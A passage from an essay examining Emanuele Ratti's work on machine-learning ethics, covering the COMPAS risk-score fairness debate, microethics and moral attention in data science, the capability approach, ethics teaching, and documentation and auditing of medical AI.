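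Ratti's example is COMPAS, a commercial program of the kind Biddle examined. American judges use its risk scores in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed more than 7,000 cases and found that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of White defendants. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that defendants in the same risk group reoffended at similar rates whatever their race.

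Both sides could be right, as an invented example shows:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high-risk | 500 | 250 |
| High-risk people who reoffend | 300 (60%) | 150 (60%) |
| Labelled low-risk | 500 | 750 |
| Low-risk people who reoffend | 100 (20%) | 150 (20%) |
| Non-reoffenders wrongly labelled high-risk | 200 of 600 (33%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |
| Reoffenders wrongly labelled low-risk | 100 of 400 (25%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |

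The labels mean the same thing in both groups, but a person in group A who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely as their counterpart in group B to get the wrong label. This happens because 40 per cent of group A reoffend, compared with 30 per cent of group B. Johnson discusses the proof that no method can equalise calibration and both error rates at once unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect. She adds that the result also applies to human judges. Choosing among these measures is a moral decision, and she takes the dispute to show how values enter the design of algorithms.

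Ratti sees the whole dispute over COMPAS as one about canons. Each side had a preferred measure, and the argument gave the impression that some better combination of data, features and metrics would make the tool acceptable. He objects that COMPAS estimates what a person will do from what similar people did, which no such combination would change. He uses "ethics" to mean questions about how one ought to live. People look back on what they have done, regret some of it, and plan to live differently. A court bypasses this when it treats their future as a continuation of other people's pasts. Ratti suggests it could instead consider whether the defendant regrets the crime, whether poverty led him to commit it, or how sincere his plans are.

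Ratti concludes that anyone who wants to promote people's "substantial freedom to an open future" ought not to use machine-learning tools where human agency is at stake. Anyone with that aim ought to give people opportunities to plan their lives by their own goals, but these tools treat what people will do as a prediction problem to solve from past instances. He considers it an advantage of his approach that it can lead to this conclusion, because a debate about canons tends to end with a proposal for a better tool.

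### Does prediction close the future?

Johnson had already connected this assumption with ethics in a footnote. She observes that, on a blunt analysis, it explains all algorithmic bias, because a program built on the expectation that the future will be like an unjust past will reproduce the injustice. Her point depends on the past having been unjust, whereas Ratti's applies even in a perfectly fair society, where a defendant could still complain that the court had judged him by other people's conduct.

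Ratti also considers the objection that courts don't decide on past records alone. He replies that machine learning encourages people to treat past records as the "objective" factors. Johnson cites research in which risk scores swayed judges' rulings. This gives Ratti's reply some support, but a judge can give weight to a score without ignoring everything else.

A further difficulty, which Ratti doesn't discuss, is that a judge without software also predicts from the past. If she refuses bail because men with this sort of record tend to abscond, she relies on the same assumption as COMPAS, with fewer cases and a less reliable memory. Ratti could accept this, since he says his argument may extend even to a person's own record when a court considers nothing else. But then he is criticizing a way of judging people that doesn't depend on machine learning.

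The alternative grounds Ratti offers for estimating future conduct, regret and sincere plans, also rely on induction. A judge who takes remorse as a sign that a man won't reoffend must think that remorseful people have tended to keep their word. If she is right, an engineer could record remorse and add it to the model as another feature, which would make it a canon. To avoid this, Ratti would have to say that remorse matters for some reason other than prediction, perhaps because a court owes a defendant a hearing as someone who can change. That view is plausible, but it concerns respect or desert and doesn't depend on how induction works.

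A probability also doesn't imply that anyone must repeat the past. Ratti writes at times as if the uniformity of nature meant that the future *has* to resemble the past, which would leave people "doomed to repeat it". In the table, 40 per cent of the people labelled high-risk never reoffend, and using a risk score only requires assuming that about the same share of similar people won't reoffend next year. Past data include people who turned their lives around, so a model based on those data will predict that some others will too.

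The number can close a person's future only through what the court does with it. If the court detains all 500 high-risk people in group A, it detains 200 who would have committed no further crime and who cannot show this. But as Johnson notes, a judge could use the same scores to decide who gets help to stay out of trouble. The inductive assumption would be the same, and the help might open up a future. So Ratti's conditional is a more convincing argument against punishing people based on predictions than against machine learning wherever human agency matters.

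### Methods that favour some values over others

A better argument against COMPAS comes from a wider thesis that Ratti developed with the philosopher Federica Russo in 2024. Philosophers usually study how values influence science. Ratti and Russo add that science also influences values, because a method or concept can promote some values over others, whatever its users intend. In medicine, for example, if researchers' concept of obesity counts only biochemical factors as causes, health officials will tend to look for treatments for individuals and may never consider regulating the food industry.

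A tool that predicts crime can help a court control crime, but it can't determine what a defendant deserves, which depends on his culpability and the harm he did. A court that adopts the tool is therefore likely to treat sentencing as crime control, even if the data are flawless and the judge believes defendants should get what they deserve. This argument doesn't rely on the claim that prediction denies people an open future. It is stronger for sentencing than for bail, because a bail hearing is already largely about what the defendant might do next, while a sentence is also supposed to fit the crime.

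In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti explains this kind of influence with an idea from the philosopher Hans Radder, who calls a technology normative when it can work stably only if people behave in certain ways. A motorway, for instance, works only if pedestrians stay off it, so building one introduces a rule about where people may walk. Ratti extends the idea to scientific methods, arguing that scientists who want machine learning to work well have to accept certain norms about what good science is.

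Cancer genomics is his main example. Molecular biologists have traditionally wanted mechanistic explanations, which identify the entities and activities involved in a process and show how they are organised to produce it. To get one from a machine-learning model, a biologist would have to match the model's components to genes, proteins or processes, and the relations between those components to relations in the cell. But these models tend to perform better with more features, and adding components makes it harder to grasp how they fit together. In earlier work with López-Rubio, Ratti argued that biologists cannot get mechanistic explanations from the best-performing models. These models can still sort tumours into types, so biologists who adopt them have a reason to prefer questions about classification and to value predictive success over explanation.

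The competing values here are both epistemic, so the example doesn't show that moral values enter inference. It does show how a method can change what a field tries to find out without anyone deciding that it should. Ratti goes further, writing that machine-learning-based science "may dictate its own values". But a laboratory with enough money and time can use a model to sort tumours and then run experiments to find out why the types differ. Ratti says the shift towards other aims is already well under way in biology, but his argument rests on what the models can and can't do. This explains why biologists would move towards classification. Finding out how far they have would require a study of what they actually work on.

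## Ethical reflection in technical work, compliance and audit

If routine technical choices can harm people, an obvious response is to make rules about them. A hospital could require every team to report its model's error rates for each ethnic group before anyone uses the model. Patients can read such a rule, an inspector can check whether the team obeyed it, and a regulator can fine the hospital if it didn't. These checks don't depend on the engineers being good people. Patients can't tell whether an engineer is conscientious, and a conscientious engineer may change jobs or be overruled by her manager.

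Ratti wants data scientists to reflect on ethics as part of their technical work. He and his co-authors defend this partly by pointing to the limits of rules.

### What rules leave out

Organisations have published many ethical principles for AI. Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls reduced them to five: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice and explicability, which covers both understanding a system and holding someone to account for it. Bezuidenhout and Ratti argue in *What Does It Mean to Embed Ethics in Data Science?* that such principles are hard to apply to daily work. For example, an analyst can't work out from the principle of justice alone how to handle a missing blood test.

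One remedy is to make the principles precise enough to become rules. Ratti and Graves borrow Matt Zwolinski and David Schmidtz's comparison of rules to trump cards, which settle a matter, and principles to weights, which someone has to balance against each other. They doubt that anyone can turn every principle into a rule. People interpret a principle such as fairness in conflicting ways, so someone must decide which interpretation becomes the rule. No list of rules will cover every case either, especially when a data scientist is among the first to try a new method in a new field. In their health-records example, a team could obey the privacy laws and acquire its data fairly, but still set aside the scans from poor neighbourhoods.

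They also worry that someone can follow a rule without thinking, and may feel that following it relieves them of responsibility for the result. Drawing on Terrence Kelly's work on professional ethics, they add that a legalistic attitude encourages people to look for loopholes. The rule-makers respond with more complicated rules, and ethics comes to seem like an outside constraint on the real work.

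The argument that rules can't cover everything is weaker than it looks. Now that Ratti and Graves have described the problem with scanned records, a hospital can require its teams to compare the patients they exclude with those they include. Most of the other examples could also go on a checklist. But somebody had to notice each problem before anyone could write a rule for it, and the people who handle the data are often best placed to notice them. Even a hospital that relies on rules therefore needs some staff with the ability that Ratti wants to teach.

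### Small decisions

Ratti and his co-authors call their approach microethics, a term Paul Komesaroff used in the 1990s to criticise medical ethics for concentrating on extreme dilemmas, such as euthanasia, and ignoring ordinary conversations between doctors and patients. For example, a doctor who says "condition" instead of "disease" may alarm a patient less, and so affect what the patient thinks she can still do with her life.

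Data science is a harder setting because an analyst cleaning a table usually doesn't meet the people whose data it contains. But her work consists of small, constantly repeated tasks, and Bezuidenhout and Ratti think each repetition is a chance to practise. They want microethics to complement macroethics, their term for the large debates about privacy or surveillance.

Ratti and his collaborators most want to develop moral attention, the ability to notice that a technical decision is ethically relevant, an idea they take from the philosopher Shannon Vallor. Ratti and Graves hesitate to call it a virtue, because a virtuous person also acts well, and someone could notice a problem and do nothing. They consider it a precondition for the virtues, since a fair-minded analyst can't act fairly if she doesn't see that fairness is at stake. Bezuidenhout and Ratti add a related ability, working out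 who deserves moral concern, including people the data leave out.

On this view, people learn moral attention much as they learn to program. They practise under someone more experienced, who explains the reasons for each choice so that learners can handle cases the teacher did not cover.

### Capabilities as a source of questions

Almost every choice affects somebody, so an analyst needs a way to decide which effects matter. Ratti and Graves use the capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which assesses a person's life by what she is really able to do and be. Someone who is fasting and someone who is starving both go without food, but only the person fasting could choose to eat. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, affiliation with others, play, and control over one's environment.

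Whether a resource gives someone a capability depends on "conversion factors". A bicycle is more useful in the Netherlands, which has cycle paths, than in a desert. In *Mark Graves on Auditing Medical AI*, Graves gives the example of a patient with diabetes. A model could use only her blood sugar, or it could also include whether she can afford insulin, has time to collect it, and understands what high blood sugar does to her body.

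The analyst asks which capabilities a technical step might affect, and which conversion factors the data reveal or hide. Suppose she is searching doctors' notes for patients who lack support from family and friends. Ratti and Graves point out that a patient who isn't a native speaker may use a more limited vocabulary, and that others leave things out from embarrassment. An analyst who thinks of this will not assume that a patient who mentioned no problem has none. If a long interview contains no mention of friends or family, she might even record that as information.

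In 2021 Ratti and Graves used Nussbaum's list of capabilities only to prompt such questions. They took no position on her claim that the capabilities are a requirement of human dignity, and they left it to data scientists and the people affected to decide whether a given effect was good or bad. This let them avoid the common complaint that her list is paternalistic, but it also means the list can't settle conflicts. A hospital with too few nurses, for example, may have to choose between helping many patients a little and helping a few patients a lot. Asking about capabilities can make people aware of that choice, but it doesn't give them a way to decide which option is right.

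Ratti and Graves (2025) go further in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, where they define a tool as ethically controversial when it has a negative effect on central capabilities, whose restriction can violate human dignity. They apply this definition to what Floridi calls soft ethics, which concerns what people ought to do beyond what the law requires. They also raise the objection that they may have replaced one vague framework with another that has the same flaws and much more theory. They answer that conversion factors make the approach practical.

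That is a fair answer for finding problems, since an analyst can look up bus routes or insurance coverage more easily than "autonomy". In the health-cost program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, she would have asked whether all patients were equally able to get medical treatment when ill, and therefore to incur costs. But calling an effect negative requires judging how much of a capability people are owed, and Ratti and Graves acknowledge that Nussbaum's threshold is unclear.

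### Protecting the data or the disadvantaged

In *Who Is a Good Data Scientist?*, Graves and Ratti (2022) argue that ethics and epistemology, the study of knowledge, cannot be separated in data science, and that this affects the responsibilities of people who work with medical data. They are replying to Curzer and Epstein, who distinguished between "protect the disadvantaged" and "protect the data". That distinction suggests that data scientists should look after the data and leave social justice to others, and a critic could object on similar grounds that ethical reflection distracts data scientists from their proper job.

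The example of the scanned records supports Graves and Ratti, because leaving the records out is bad for both the data and the patients. But the aims of keeping data accurate and protecting the disadvantaged can conflict. An analyst who deleted an accurate finding because it might stigmatise a poor district would be protecting the disadvantaged by making the data less accurate. Douglas's rule that values must never serve as evidence forbids this. An analyst often has to consider both aims in the same decision, as Graves and Ratti say, but she still needs to know which of them she is serving.

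Another worry is that data scientists don't know enough about society to do this well. Ratti and Graves accept that this criticism is important and recommend basic training in the field where a system will operate, so that someone who builds software for schools knows what teachers do. They also say that data scientists should be humble, and that social scientists and the people affected should help decide on the design. Data scientists are still needed because nobody else can easily see the effects of technical choices. A social scientist may know that transport affects health without realising that a rule for dropping incomplete records will remove the patients who have no car.

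### Learning by practice

Bezuidenhout and Ratti (2024), in *Character comes from practice*, describe how they teach ethical reflection at the CODATA-RDA Schools for Research Data Science. These are two-week residential courses for early-career researchers, many of them from low- and middle-income countries. Sixteen schools had taught more than 500 people when the paper was written. Students get five hours of formal ethics teaching and do short exercises after the technical modules.

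One exercise comes after students learn to use GitHub, a website where programmers share code. GitHub restricts access in countries under American sanctions, and the teacher asks whether that is a reason not to use it. Students vote for one of four answers, ranging from "it's not my problem" to the view that shutting researchers out is unjust, and then discuss the result. In another exercise, they consider how a chart might mislead people, either because its author lacked the right training or because she was in a hurry and didn't check it.

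Bezuidenhout and Ratti hope that five hours of training can produce "proto-virtues", early abilities that further practice can strengthen. They don't claim that it can produce a virtue, and they compare it to a programming course, which doesn't produce experts either.

The exercises may teach students to discuss ethical questions well without making them any better at spotting those questions alone, which moral attention requires. When a teacher asks about sanctions, she has already noticed the issue for them. The language models that Zhang and Coston tested had a similar weakness, since they usually needed a hint in the prompt.

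The comparison with technical skills also depends on students having role models. Ratti and Graves admit they know of no tradition of data scientists who teach ethics as an ordinary part of technical work. Bezuidenhout and Ratti suggest looking in online programming communities and international research networks. Students can find mentors there, but people usually become prominent in such communities by writing good code.

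The history of research ethics training in the United States is another reason for caution. The National Institutes of Health made training in responsible conduct compulsory in 1989, and the National Science Foundation followed in 1997. Bezuidenhout and Ratti cite Jiin-Yu Chen, who found that these programmes were meant to improve researchers' character and judgement but often turned into box-ticking. Bezuidenhout and Ratti blame a focus on compliance, which they hope to avoid by tying ethics to technical tasks. But their training could also become box-ticking if it were made compulsory.

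Ratti and his co-authors describe how they teach the course but report no measurements of whether it changes what students later do. Yet they hold codes of conduct to a stricter standard, citing work by McNamara and colleagues on whether a professional code changes software developers' ethical decisions as evidence that codes are ineffective by themselves. Chen found that research-ethics programmes differ so much in their aims and methods of evaluation that they are hard to compare. A fair test of moral attention would give trained and untrained students the same flawed data set, without mentioning ethics, and count how many in each group investigate the missing patients.

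Learning through repetition also assumes that people will keep doing the repetitive work. Bertran and colleagues tested AI agents that carried out whole analyses, including the small choices a student would practise on. A data scientist who delegates data cleaning to an agent may still review the result, but she gets less of the practice that is supposed to make her good at reviewing it. Graves proposes supplementing human monitoring of medical AI with an AI monitor trained in both health and ethics. Someone would then have to judge whether the monitor was detecting the right things.

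### Documenting the choices

In 2022 Ratti and Graves also called on developers of medical AI to document their technical choices and explain the values behind them.

The proposal is a response to the philosopher Alex London, who argues that doctors don't need to understand how a medical algorithm reaches its answers. Medicine already uses drugs that work for unknown reasons, and London thinks rigorous testing for a specific use should be enough for algorithms too.

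A well-known pneumonia model shows both the appeal and the difficulty of this view. The model rated patients with asthma as unlikely to die, because doctors had treated them more aggressively. Suppose that 5 per cent of pneumonia patients with asthma die, compared with 10 per cent of other pneumonia patients, but that 20 per cent of those with asthma would die without the aggressive treatment. A model trained on these records will predict a 5 per cent risk for patients with asthma, and a test on other records from the same hospital will confirm it. If the hospital uses these predictions to decide who can safely go home, it will send the patients with asthma home first, without the treatment that had lowered their risk.

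London proposes stating a tool's intended use precisely and testing the tool for that use. Ratti and Graves agree that testing is essential, but they think a regulator must also know how the developers built the tool. They compare AI tools to medical devices rather than drugs, and say the maker of a device should explain why its design suits its purpose. In the pneumonia case, a developer who had to justify the training data would have to say whether the recorded deaths reflected the illness alone or the illness after treatment. London also says the data should suit the decision, so he could accept much of this. The dispute is mostly about whether regulators need the developers' reasons as well as test results.

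In a 2019 discussion paper, the US Food and Drug Administration had already called for "good machine learning practices" but left them largely unspecified. Ratti and Graves go through the pipeline and suggest what developers should explain at each stage, such as whether a setting was a convenient default or the result of careful tuning. This would help with the inherited conventions that Magnus describes, because a developer who has to defend a default must at least notice that she used one.

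Rune Nyrup, a philosopher who has written about transparency in machine learning, shows that such explanations can miss a choice's effects. He distinguishes between the values that motivated a choice and the effects it will have on things people care about. A developer can usually explain why she defined a problem in a certain way. If a company judges job applicants by predicted sales, for instance, its reasons are easy to state and criticise. But a choice made from innocent motives can still have harmful effects. The designers of the health-cost program could have given honest, sensible reasons for using costs. An alert reader might have objected, but measuring the harm required a comparison with patients' actual illnesses.

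Sometimes developers have made no relevant choice to explain. One system for classifying skin lesions learned that photographs of malignant lesions were more likely to include a ruler. Its designers had not decided to treat rulers as a sign of cancer, so a complete record of their reasons would not have mentioned it. Nyrup concludes that developers must also test what their systems do, and he warns that even then they may miss subtler effects. His argument makes London's tests essential. Documentation is most useful for choices that people knew they were making, and moral attention could make them aware of more of their choices.

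### Auditing beyond compliance

Ratti and Graves say explicitly that compliance should not be abandoned, but that "it should not be all that matters". According to the University of Bristol, Ratti led a 2023 project on ethics-based auditing of medical AI. Graves explains that an ordinary audit checks whether software meets regulations or other stated criteria, while an ethics-based audit checks whether it fits ethical values. In their version, auditors examine how the software affects people's ability to achieve the health goals they choose.

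Ratti has also become more sympathetic to principles. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (Ratti 2025) sorts the field by its practitioners' aims. "Ethics and AI" judges a system's tasks and goals by outside standards, such as human rights. "Ethics in AI" tries to build ethical commitments into the system, for instance by choosing a measure of fairness. "Ethics of AI" studies how systems and shared human activities, such as medicine and education, change each other. Ratti argues that critics who call principles too vague for engineers often expect principles to do what "ethics in AI" does. Principles are more like a constitution, which gives a general direction and leaves communities to work out the detailed standards.

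This qualifies the complaint he made earlier with Bezuidenhout that principles are hard to apply. It also makes his position more plausible, because a community working out standards needs members who can see where a principle applies to a technical choice. He leaves the kind of ethics teaching he practises out of the classification because he thinks it still needs more theory.

An attentive analyst can do only so much about political problems. Bezuidenhout and Ratti call an issue moral when it concerns how a tool affects people's lives and choices, and political when those effects extend to a whole society. An analyst who notices that a clinic's patients are missing from the data can argue for processing the scans, but she can't give the clinic the money for electronic records. Ratti and Avigail Ferdman discussed how morality relates to politics in a 2024 article about what to teach engineering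 students.

Ratti observes that people who want to build ethical commitments into a company's systems need to persuade their colleagues, which is difficult when the changes would reduce profits. An engineer is better off if a law or company rule already requires the changes she wants, because she doesn't have to win the argument alone.
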